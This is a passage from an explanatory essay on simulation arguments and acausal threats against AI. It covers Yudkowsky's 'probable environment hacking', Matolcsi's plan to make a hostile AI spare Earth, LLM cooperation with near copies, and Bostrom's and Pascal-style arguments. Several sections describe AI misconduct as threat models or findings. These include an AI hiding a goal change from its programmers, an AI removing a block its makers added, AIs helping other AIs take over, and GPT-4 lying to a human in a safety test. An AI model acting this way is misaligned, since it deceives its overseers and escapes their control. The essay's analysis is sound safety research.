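4. It goes on trying to do what its programmer wants, and so does what the superintelligence wants.

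The simulations might use very few resources compared with what the real AI could gain, since it could go on to control every galaxy within reach of Earth.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about the physical causes of what it observes, and treats itself as part of the world it is reasoning about.
- It believes that distant superintelligences probably follow policy-based decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
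- Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so a change in those beliefs can change what it tries to do.

The superintelligence never interacts with the real AI and can harm it only through the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so an AI that never thought about distant minds would be immune. Like Roko's AI, the superintelligence would rather bluff, making the real AI believe in the copies without having to run them. An AI with only a vague idea of distant minds should therefore doubt that the copies exist.

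Under Elga's indifference principle, that doubt protects the AI as it protected Dave. But under some other theories, a world is more probable if it contains more minds in the AI's position. On those theories, an AI that starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that some mind is running 999 copies of it should end up 99% sure that it is a copy.

The AI might also act as if it were real because, as Matolcsi argued in the Oracle's case, real decisions matter far more than simulated ones. In a forum discussion, one participant accepted this answer for an AI that already knows what it values, but not for one that is still learning its values from people. Such an AI might decide that its teachers are "mumans", beings that a superintelligence called Mu has made to look human but hold Mu's values. Another participant replied that Mu can corrupt only what simulated copies of the AI learn, so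 a real AI that ignored every simulation hypothesis would learn from real humans. That seems right, but nobody has defined a simulation hypothesis precisely enough for a program to ignore it.

A simpler precaution is a switch that acts directly on the AI's inputs, whoever the AI thinks is pressing it. A distant mind can change what the AI believes about its programmers, but it can't stop people in the real world from using the switch.

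### Should early AIs avoid the subject?

*Modeling distant superintelligences*, on the website Arbital, gives stricter advice. It says the first advanced AIs should not think about aliens at all, unless people have extremely good reason to trust their values and robustness. Yudkowsky used Arbital to explain his ideas about AI safety.

Probable environment hacking is one of four dangers the article lists. The AI might also model a hostile superintelligence in so much detail that the model breaks out and takes control. It might, in effect, blackmail itself by imagining another AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and threatens to do something terrible unless the first AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. Finally, a detailed enough model of an alien civilisation might contain conscious beings, whom the AI could harm unintentionally. None of this applies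 to an agent that cannot model a dangerous mind or consider policy-based decision theories.

A critic who commented on the article was not worried about the first of these dangers, for three reasons. First, speculating about aliens would have to be a much better route to powerful AI than ordinary research, which would require ordinary research to be extremely slow. Second, an AI with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so the important problem is whether it can judge its own weaknesses, which people have to solve anyway. Third, researchers who raise bizarre worries on thin evidence make it harder for others to raise serious ones that sound strange.

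According to the reply, the danger concerns an AI whose designers have deliberately limited its goals, though it has the computing power to do much more. If such an AI models a hostile mind without such limits, the modeled mind may be more dangerous than the AI, despite being smaller. The reply included the concession that this should not be a priority when explaining AI risk to people who already have trouble taking it seriously.

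Even people who accept the advice don't know how to follow it. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* defines the term as a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only crude models of that part. Ideally, the AI would also not want to remove the limit. According to the article, nobody has investigated how to achieve this, and most facts are connected to other facts. For example, an AI that wonders why astronomers have found no alien civilisations is already close to thinking about the forbidden subject.

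The 2024 forum essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI would remove a block on thinking about distant superintelligences. In its example, people have given an AI good values and one narrow task, such as putting two strawberries that match cell for cell on a plate. The AI becomes slightly smarter than its makers and notices that its thoughts go wrong whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values. Its makers seem to have added the block to protect it. But an alien superintelligence that had already taken control of the AI and was posing as its makers would want the same block. The AI therefore feels obliged to remove the block because it wants to be sure it is serving real humans.

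The essay concludes that people should instead make the AI's "logical immune system" trustworthy, so that it can think about alien superintelligences safely. Its author admits having no idea how to do this and relying on a single scenario. The scenario also assumes that the block is imperfect, since an AI that could not think about alien superintelligences at all could not suspect them of installing it. But any block people could build would probably be imperfect, and the essay gives a good reason not to rely on one alone.

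### Turning the doubt against a hostile AI

If an AI can come to doubt that its world is real, people might be able to use the doubt themselves. Under Nelson's 2007 proposal, a hostile AI would have to behave well in case a friendly AI was testing it in a simulation. Nelson thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of working, and that this was enough to make it worth attempting. On the same blog page as *Adam Elga on deterrence*, he lists six ways it could fail:

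1. The AI destroys the world before it considers that it might be in a simulation.
2. Its way of reasoning differs from ideal probability theory, and it wrongly rejects the idea.
3. Its makers are sure that their own world is real and program the AI to assume the same.
4. It comes out of an evolutionary process that favours AIs that act as though they are not in a simulation.
5. It follows something like evidential decision theory and creates a large number of simulated copies of itself.
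6. Its goals refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a rule never to let anyone manipulate it.

Nelson noted that the AI is making a mistake in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. The fifth case is a version of Elga's brain race. Nelson also guessed that Elga would refuse to surrender in Dr. Evil's place. If he was right, the plan requires an AI to act on Elga's argument even though Elga would not.

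Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it "anthropic capture". He presented it as a possible way to control an advanced AI, which would try to behave as its simulators wished because it thought they might reward it.

Nate Soares argued against such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He expects that an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would know when it had reached the real world, even if people had trained it in a series of increasingly realistic simulations to keep it unsure. The real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could build now, and the AI could test for this by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring certain large numbers. The real world would also be the first place where the AI found a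 convincing explanation of how it came to exist.

In a second plan, people promise that if the AI gives them half of the reachable universe, they will use it to run many copies of the AI and reward the copies for being generous. Suppose they set aside 1% of the universe for the reward. An AI that refuses can turn everything into paperclips, for a score of 1, while an AI that agrees gets its own half and the reward, for a score of 0.51. Refusing is better however many copies people promise to run, because the reward can only come from what the AI has given them.

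People could threaten to make the copies suffer if the AI refuses, but Soares expects an AI with a policy-based decision theory to ignore such threats. He also asks why anyone simulating the AI would want it to be kind to humans, since they might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals skilfully or for making corkscrews.

### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi designed a plan to avoid these objections. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), he supposes that humanity, or a civilisation like it, builds a safe superintelligence and spreads across much of the universe. The civilisation then simulates many societies that are about to build an AI, and watches what happens when an AI takes over.

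An AI passes the test if it leaves people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, protects them from other dangerous AIs, and binds itself to do so before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators then give it ten real planets. They give an AI that fails at most a server to run on, but don't torture it. Matolcsi wants even the AIs that fail to be glad they exist, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer does not count as a threat.

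A hostile AI that took over our world would not know whether it was being tested. If it spared Earth, it would lose one planet if the world was real and gain ten if it was in the test. When *s* is the probability that it is in the test, sparing Earth pays if

10*s* > 1 − *s*,

or whenever *s* is more than 1 in 11. The AI can go on to take the rest of the universe, so it gives up very little. Because the simulators pay in real planets, the plan also works on many AIs that care only about things outside any simulation, which answers part of Nelson's sixth worry.

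Despite the title, Matolcsi denies that there is any trick. People in the worlds where things went well are paying to save people in the worlds where they went badly. So the calculation can leave out the number of copies. Let *p* be the share of relevant worlds in which humans keep control, *G* the total payment they make in each of those worlds, and *c* what it costs the AI to spare Earth. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should spare Earth if

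*pG* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *p* is a tenth and *c* is one planet, any offer above nine planets is enough. If *p* is one in a million, the offer must exceed about a million planets, which a civilisation spread across many galaxies could easily provide.

But an AI that spares Earth may lose more than one planet. The fastest way to conquer space might be to turn Earth into a factory, and while the AI waits, galaxies drift permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, including what alien civilisations might take in the meantime. To compensate the AI for such a delay, the survivors would have to give it about one part in 11 million of everything they own if *p* is a tenth, but ten times everything they own if *p* is one in a billion.

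A reader objected that the AI, once it had won, could use few resources to run simulations of its own, so that its younger self would expect to be in one of those and would ignore humanity's offer. Matolcsi answered that the simulations would take few resources compared with the reward, and that the AI would have to offer more than the humans did. An AI with linear values would never give up more than a planet's worth of resources to gain one planet, whereas some humans would gladly give up ten planets to save the Earth. He agreed that an ideal reasoner would care only about the size of the offer, not the number of simulations. He would still run many of them, because the first AI to take over might be a less sophisticated reasoner that is impressed by the odds of being simulated.

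Other readers doubted that the survivors would keep their side of the deal. Once they were safe, ten planets full of happy people might seem better to them than one rescued Earth in another world, and a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would agree. For that reason, Matolcsi wanted to bind himself in advance. One reader compared this to a child who vows to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a child who vowed to spend only one part in a hundred million of it would probably keep his word.

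He also lists cases in which the plan fails even if the survivors are generous. The AI might consider so many possible simulators that humans no longer stand out. Its goals might be so cruel that giving it ten planets would be wrong. It might refuse to give up a real planet for one promised by simulators it has never seen. It might also kill billions of people while taking over, because being the first AI to seize power is worth far more to it than the planets it would lose as a penalty.

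### Could the survivors afford it?

Soares replied in the comments under Matolcsi's essay. He thought the argument didn't need the simulations and depended on whether the survivors would have enough to offer. They discussed this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches that all exist.

Soares argued that people may be unsure whether humanity will survive even though nearly all the branches that start from the present have the same outcome. A 20% chance of survival might mean that humanity survives in a fifth of the branches, or that there is a 20% chance it survives in almost all of them and an 80% chance it dies in almost all of them. If survival required 75 quantum coin tosses to all come up heads, the survivors' branches would have a total weight of one in 2^75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. Even if the survivors gave everything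 they had in exchange, they would struggle to get a single star for people in the other branches.

Matolcsi and another commenter found this number far too pessimistic. Quantum events affect which children are born. If Soares thinks his own work lowers the risk of disaster by even one part in ten billion, the few quantum events that led to his birth changed humanity's chances by about that much, which is far more than one part in 2^75. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses fifty years ago could probably have saved humanity. He was less sure about tosses starting now, and thought people who could already see the AI's factories approaching were almost certainly beyond help.

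The earlier the branches split, the more survivors there are, but the less reason they have to help us in particular. People whose history diverged from ours a few years ago would recognise us as themselves, while people whose history diverged generations ago would have a huge number of doomed populations to choose from. They would also compete with other bidders, such as an AI in another branch that wants to make staples and might offer its last two planets for our one.

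Soares had also argued that the survivors couldn't tell which AI to reward, since the AI that killed their counterparts might want gold obelisks instead of paperclips. Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem because simulators can observe what each AI wants before they reward it. The argument about the number of survivors is harder to answer, and it depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Soares thought it more likely that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to kind aliens.

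Matolcsi's argument gives some AIs a reason to leave people alive, provided that humanity's chances of success across the relevant worlds aren't astronomically small. But a paperclip maker that spares Earth for a human simulator could destroy it for a simulator with more resources, and the more seriously an AI takes distant minds, the more easily they can exploit it. Matolcsi replies that successful humans are the first simulators a young AI on Earth would think of, so it might already have bound itself to protect people before it considered anyone else.

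### How language models treat their near copies

All of this depends on how an AI would reason about minds that resemble its own. Researchers have begun to measure this in language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to another player, then had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with that player. The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model made every decision ten times.

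| Model | What it did as the score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
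| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves at every score |

The six models in the first three rows never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated by a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly looked for the move that was best for themselves, which suggests that they did not cooperate out of kindness. As the score rose, more of them argued that the other player would choose as they did. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate agent whose move it couldn't affect.

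Kundu and colleagues describe the cooperators' reasoning with a modified version of the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In their version, a player who switches expects a similar opponent to switch too with probability *b*. In LessWrong's version of the game, players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. When both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects 10*b* dollars, which is more than $1 if *b* is above 10%. When both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection expects *b* + 15(1 − *b*) dollars, which is no more than $10 if *b* is at least 5/14, or about 36%. At *b* = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 exact copies must choose whatever is best for them jointly.

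Some of the models were easily persuaded that they resembled the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it very similar to their own. An AI this credulous might also accept a weak argument that a distant superintelligence reasons as it does. But these models were playing a short game with made-up stakes, and several were small models whose makers have since built better ones. A superintelligence would have much better evidence about other minds, and might have changed how it makes decisions.

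When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it found that more capable models tended to favour evidential over causal decision theory in their answers to written questions about Newcomb-like problems. Other researchers had reported the same pattern the year before. Evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer on most of these problems, so the trend could be towards either.

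Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, after excluding 16 that also measured something else. One excluded question asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce a causal reasoner. The model answered "no" all four times, which counts as a causal answer but may only mean it saw no need for a warning. Cooper judged that the evidential and functional theories agree on 13 of the 17 questions, so functional reasoning can't explain the model's departures from the evidential answer there. The usual evidential theory differed from the policy-based ones on only two of the 17. The model does not seem to follow any of these theories consistently.

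An AI could act on hopes about future simulators without being superintelligent or having a consistent decision theory. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay about AIs that care mainly about doing well by whatever standard training applies to them, speculates that such an AI might help other AIs take over because it expects the winners to reward it afterwards. The essay credits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with the related idea that even an AI that cares only about the immediate future might do this, because it believes it is already in a simulation run by those future AIs.

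## How likely are simulators who want something from us?

An AI has good reason to suspect that its surroundings are a test, because its makers test it, but humans have no such evidence about themselves. People who think our world might be a simulation usually rely on Bostrom's 2003 argument, which starts from ordinary expectations about technology.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that physical laws are known to allow. An ancestor simulation is a simulation of a civilisation's own past, or of a variation on it, in which the people are conscious. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

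1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *f*p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, *f*i the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

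*f*sim = (*f*p × *f*i × *N*) / (*f*p × *f*i × *N* + 1).

The 1 stands for each civilisation's single real history. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a million. The product is 100, so 100 people in every 101 are simulated. Bostrom expects *N* to be so large that *f*sim must be close to 1 unless *f*p or *f*i is close to zero.

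He bases this on the computing power needed to simulate brains. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, so he calculates that all human thought to date has taken 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His figures multiply to about ten times as much, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate all of human history in a second using a tiny part of its power.

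Simulating people's surroundings in full would take far more computing power than simulating their brains, but Bostrom thinks simulators could leave out whatever nobody notices. They could omit the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when someone used a microscope. If anyone did notice a mistake, they could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene without it.

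The last step is that if nearly everyone with experiences like yours is simulated, and you can't tell whether you are, you should think you're probably simulated. This goes further than Elga's rule about exact copies, because it covers people whose experiences are only broadly similar.

Bostrom does not conclude that we live in a simulation. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself, or expects posthumans to find ancestor simulations cruel, can accept every step of his argument. He suggested assigning roughly equal probability to the three alternatives, or about one third to our living in a simulation. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, nobody can consistently believe there is a significant chance that our descendants will run ancestor simulations without also believing that we live in one now.

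### Does the argument start from what we already believe?

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of arguing that we are probably simulated. In one, we start with our standard picture of the world, including the simulations we expect our descendants to run, and then claim that we can't tell which of the people in it we are.

Carlsmith thinks this fails, because on the standard picture none of the simulated people will see what he sees. Our descendants won't know which books he had on his shelf, so nobody in their simulations will have the same set. If he believes the picture, he can look at his books and conclude that he isn't one of the simulated people. He compares this to a future in which the government allows only simulations of squid people. Humans who expected many simulated squid people would still have no reason to think they were squid people themselves.

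Still, he doesn't think a bookshelf proves anything. He imagines a scientist about to press a button that will create nine simulations of her present experience, perfect except for the random specks of light in her field of vision. It would be silly of her to point to one of the specks as proof that she is the original.

In the version he prefers, Carlsmith starts from how probable different worlds were before anyone had looked at them, rather than taking the standard picture for granted. Suppose a world contains one real history and nine simulated ones, and his bookshelf is in just one of the ten. Beforehand, he has no more reason to expect it in the real history than in any particular simulation. Seeing the books doesn't help him tell which one he is in, since he would see them in all ten cases. If he gives a 5% probability to being in the real history of such a world, he therefore has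 to give 5% to each of the nine simulations, or 45% in total.

Carlsmith could also respond by deciding that worlds with many simulations are improbable, so that he can still think he is real. He worries that the reasoning proves too much. Suppose that scientists found simulations to be impossibly expensive, every government banned them, and an asteroid was about to kill everyone. A vast civilisation might be running a trillion simulations of people with exactly that evidence. Unless such a civilisation was more than a trillion times less probable to begin with, people following the same reasoning would have to believe in it, whatever they learned about computers. Comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people and a similar structure would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith admits that deciding which structures are similar takes judgement. He remains wary of both arguments.

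In a 2026 blog post, *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz is less troubled. He gives the simulation hypothesis a very low prior probability, as he does the hypothesis that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which also fits all the evidence so far. He also thinks the argument that we are simulated undermines itself. It relies on what we know about brains and computers, but if we are simulated, our science may be no guide to the world where the computer is. He sees the same fault in the argument that we are Boltzmann brains, because the physics that predicts them also implies that we live on a planet.

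Bostrom answers that if we are simulated, his third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. This defends the claim that at least one of the three alternatives holds, but it does little to make the third one likely, because it relies on the evidence only in the case where we are not simulated. So the figure of one third is a rough way of dividing probability among the alternatives when we don't know which is true, and someone who starts out as sceptical as Schwarz doesn't have to accept it.

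### The cost of a universe, a planet or a brain

Several recent papers debate whether anyone could run such a simulation. Storing and erasing information takes energy, and Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much energy three simulations would need. He uses the holographic principle, according to which the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area.

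| What the simulators compute | Bits of information | Energy needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | About 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 | About as much as turning a whole cluster of stars into energy |
| The Earth in coarse detail | 1.65 × 10^51 | What the Sun gives off in two minutes |

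The energy for the coarse Earth is affordable, but the time is not. Vazza sets the level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected after they passed through the planet. To follow them, the simulation has to advance in steps of about 4 × 10^−32 seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that known physics allows, would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (He prints the lower figure as 14 million, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds come to about 1.3 million years.)

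He also tries a longer time step, equal to the shortest time anyone has measured directly. The simulation would then run 40 to 10,000 times slower than real time and use as much power as a quasar or a collision between galaxy clusters. The people inside wouldn't notice the slowness, and a simulator could simulate a century in as little as 4,000 years, but it's hard to imagine anyone supplying that much power.

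Vazza assumes the simulators' universe has the same laws and constants as ours. When he varied six constants at random across a million imaginary universes, he found that the coarse Earth could run in real time on a modest power supply in some of them. He doesn't claim those universes could contain life.

Edge and Brown answered Vazza in a 2026 commentary in the same journal, and in a post called *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* they say that his paper does not address Bostrom's basic premise. They have a point, mainly because the two calculations differ in how much they include. Vazza's coarse Earth needs about 4 × 10^82 operations for each simulated second, whereas Bostrom allows at most 10^36 for the whole of human history. Differences in physics matter less, since Bostrom's simulators are our own descendants or people much like them, and his estimates use the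 physics we know.

Bostrom's simulators would compute the brains of the neutrino physicists and make up the readings on their detector. Vazza lets his own simulators feed astronomers fake data about everything beyond the Earth, and it isn't clear why neutrino physicists should be harder to fool. A 2026 preprint, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, similarly proposes a simulation that computes events only as observers need them. Such shortcuts are difficult because billions of people can compare their observations, so the invented details must agree with each other for centuries. Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed for the brains leaves out the computation needed to keep these details consistent.

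Other authors ask whether any computer, however powerful, could reproduce our physics. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of the universe would contain truths that no algorithm can establish, and concludes that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". The conclusion assumes that the simulators' machines can do no more than an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory, and that our universe actually does something such a computer cannot.

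*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) disputes the second assumption. Undecidable problems would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve them to get from one moment to the next, and there is no evidence that it does. In the Game of Life, for example, no program can answer every question about what a pattern will eventually do, but any laptop can compute the next step. Even if physics did contain something uncomputable, simulators would only have to reproduce what people observe.

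Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, starts from the physical Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that a computer can reproduce any physical process, and reaches the opposite conclusion. He uses a theorem in computer science that allows a program to work with a complete description of itself to prove that we might be in a simulation that we ourselves are running. The proof shows that this is possible in principle, but gives no reason to think that anyone has done it.

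None of this work rules out simulated people. Vazza's figures are strong evidence against simulators who share our physics and compute a whole planet in fine detail. They leave open a simulation of only brains and appearances, which would take less computing power, or simulators whose physics is nothing like ours, about whom we know least.

### From being simulated to having something to fear

Bostrom thought that even if we live in a simulation, we should keep planning much as before, because the best way to learn how the simulators have set up our world is to study it in the ordinary way. A person would have reason to act differently out of fear only if four more things were true, besides our living in a simulation.

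To want something from us, the simulators would have to pay attention to us. They might instead be studying the climate, or one famous leader, with everyone else included only as background. Schwarz asks why we should assume that anyone is running the simulation, since a chance arrangement of matter in the outer universe might have produced the computer.

They would also have to want something that we can choose to give them, and respond according to whether we do. Simulators who want to know how a war would have gone, for example, may start the program and leave it alone until it finishes. Finally, we would have to be able to tell what they want. If the first four conditions hold and this one fails, the simulators may be dangerous, but we have no reason to act one way rather than another.

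The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a simulation | 30% | 30% |
| The simulators attend to us | 30% | 9% |
| They want something we can supply | 20% | 1.8% |
| They respond to what we do | 30% | 0.54% |
| We can tell what they want | 5% | 0.027% |

The combined probability is about 1 in 3,700. Giving each condition an even chance would make it 1 in 32, while giving each 10% would make it 1 in 100,000. Good evidence for one condition might make several others more likely too. For example, a message written in the stars would suggest that the simulators existed, cared about us and were prepared to say what they wanted.

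Without a message, the last condition is especially hard to meet. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that many simulators would want entertainment, and advised people to be amusing, take part in important events and keep the famous people around them happy. But if the simulators are historians, they want to see what people would have done in a real world, and performing for them would spoil the experiment. The best way to please them would be to behave as if they didn't exist. We have no evidence about which kind of simulator is more common, so we have about as much reason to ignore them as to perform for them.

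### Could a test end the world?

The philosopher Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that historians simulating our world might end it if we built ancestor simulations of our own or discovered that we were in one.

The first danger is that simulations we run could use too much of the simulators' computing power. Everything computed inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' machine. If they ran a million simulations and the people in each ran a million more, the machine would have to support a trillion, and the next level would add a million times as many. Programmers usually stop a runaway program. The simulators could instead change our physics so that our computers failed, or change our minds so that we lost interest, but then the simulation would no longer show them what people like us would have done.

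Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. The program ends any simulation in which Margaret decides to run it. She assigns running it a value of 1 if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, because she would then die. She assigns not running it a value of 0. Her simulations have the same reasons she does, so they will probably make the same decision. If she decides to run the program, she is therefore almost certainly simulated. An evidential reasoner would expect running it to have a value close to −1, and so would refuse.

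A causal reasoner has more trouble deciding. The more confident she becomes that she will run the program, the more she should expect it to kill her. But once she leans towards refusing, she has less reason to think she is simulated, and running it starts to look safe. Some causal theorists hold that their theory gives her no stable answer.

If Margaret refuses, for reasons that the real Margaret would share, she can infer that nobody ran the program and that she is real. Greene thinks similar reasoning may apply to civilisations. If they generally see the danger and refrain, hardly anyone runs ancestor simulations, which is Bostrom's second alternative. Greene's argument for caution is therefore also an argument that we are probably not simulated.

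The second danger concerns experiments. In *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2014) asked what we might see if somebody were computing our universe on a grid of points. The most energetic cosmic rays might then arrive in a pattern that reflected the directions of the grid. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect advanced civilisations, lists similar things to look for, including the limits of a computational grid, rounding errors in physical laws and signs of saved computing power.

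Greene compares such a test to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the physicists find nothing, they learn little, because a better simulation would hide its grid. If they find the grid, the simulated history no longer matches anything that would have happened in a real world, and it may no longer be useful to historians. He thinks scientists should not run an experiment that might destroy everyone unless the chance is extremely small. He notes that even a 0.001% risk of a giant implosion would have counted heavily against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

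Greene denies that this is Pascal's wager again, since he relies on no infinite rewards or punishments and starts from a specific hypothesis supported by how people write and use simulations now. The distinction is fair, but he never estimates the probability that a successful test would end the world. Bostrom's remark about going back a few seconds also suggests that the historians could simply correct the cosmic-ray data and carry on. That correction would bring the simulation closer to real history, so Greene's objection to changes that make a simulation less accurate would not apply.

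David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham replied to Greene in the same journal, *Erkenntnis*. They argue that simulators may be just as interested in simulated worlds as in real ones. Even if simulators care only about real worlds, learning that we are simulated might hardly change ordinary life, since people would still go to work and fight elections. And physicists in a real world could wrongly conclude that it was a simulation, so historians might want to know what happens when people believe this. Each argument weakens the reason for ending a simulation whose inhabitants find out that they are simulated. Greene's case against building ancestor simulations is stronger, because they would demand computing power whatever the simulators were interested in, but nobody can build one yet.

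### A simulator who lies

Susan Schneider's *Illusory world skepticism* (2024) describes Pandora, a superintelligent AI who, unlike Greene's simulators, wants to deceive for its own sake. She builds a simulation as unlike her own world as she can, with false laws of nature, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills its internet with AIs that spread lies.

Schneider, who is also a philosopher, is answering David Chalmers. In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that even if we live in a simulation, tables and trees are real things made of bits, so most of our ordinary beliefs are true. She accepts that simulated objects are real but points out that their maker may still have arranged them to mislead us. Her case that this might actually have happened has three parts:

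- Only a superintelligent AI with a quantum computer could simulate a universe as complex as ours.
- Some alien civilisations may be billions of years older than ours, and the most advanced have probably merged with their AIs or given way to them.
- AIs can be deceptive. In one safety test, GPT-4 hired a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and told him that it was a human with poor eyesight.

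She does not think an illusory world is probable. She writes that, if Bostrom's argument succeeds, the likelihood "may not even reach ten percent", but she considers it too high to dismiss as fiction. Multiplying ten percent, as an upper limit, by Bostrom's one third gives a little over 3%.

Even that is hard to support, because her evidence comes from inside the world she suspects is simulated. If Pandora invented our laws of nature and our history, then we can't reliably infer anything about who built the simulation from quantum mechanics, the ages of distant planets or the behaviour of GPT-4. The evidence is more useful if the simulators copied their own world fairly faithfully, but then there is less deception to worry about. It is also unclear whether very old AIs would resemble a chatbot from 2023.

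Pandora also makes a poor blackmailer, because she wants her victims to be wrong about everything, including her. The better she succeeds, the less they can know about what would please or anger her. People who suspected she existed would have good reason to doubt what they had learned, but they would have no idea how to obey her.

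## How should a tiny chance of an enormous harm be weighed?

The invented figures for simulators who want something from us came to about 1 in 3,700, and many people would stop worrying at that point. But expected value also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that obeying a threat costs *c*, and that refusing brings a harm *D* with probability *p*. Obeying then has the higher expected value whenever

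*p* × *D* > *c*.

If refusing carries a 1 in 3,700 chance of the threatened harm, giving in has the better expected value whenever that harm is more than 3,700 times as bad as giving in. If you lower the probability to one in a trillion, the threatener can describe a harm a quadrillion times as bad as giving in, and he can just as easily name a bigger number.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulated world of the 1999 film) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, with a 3 at every level. 3↑↑↑↑3 is much larger still.

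The stranger's story is extremely improbable, but under the universal prior it isn't improbable enough to offset the harm it threatens, because a short program can specify a gigantic number of victims. Adding 100 bits to the description lowers the probability by a factor of about 10^30, but it can raise the number of victims by far more. Yudkowsky suggests writing a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction hardly changes it.

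He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI that would multiply the tiny probability by the enormous harm and have no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring him 100 livres the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, but Pascal sensibly replies that this promise is much less believable than the first.

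The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has such powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. His mistake is naming a probability that no longer falls as the promise grows. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days and give up one, so he hands over his wallet.

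### Putting a limit on how bad things can be

One way to justify keeping the wallet is to limit utility, the number a theory uses to measure how good or bad an outcome is. If nothing can be more than a billion times as bad as losing five dollars, it isn't worth paying five dollars to avoid a threat with a probability below one in a billion.

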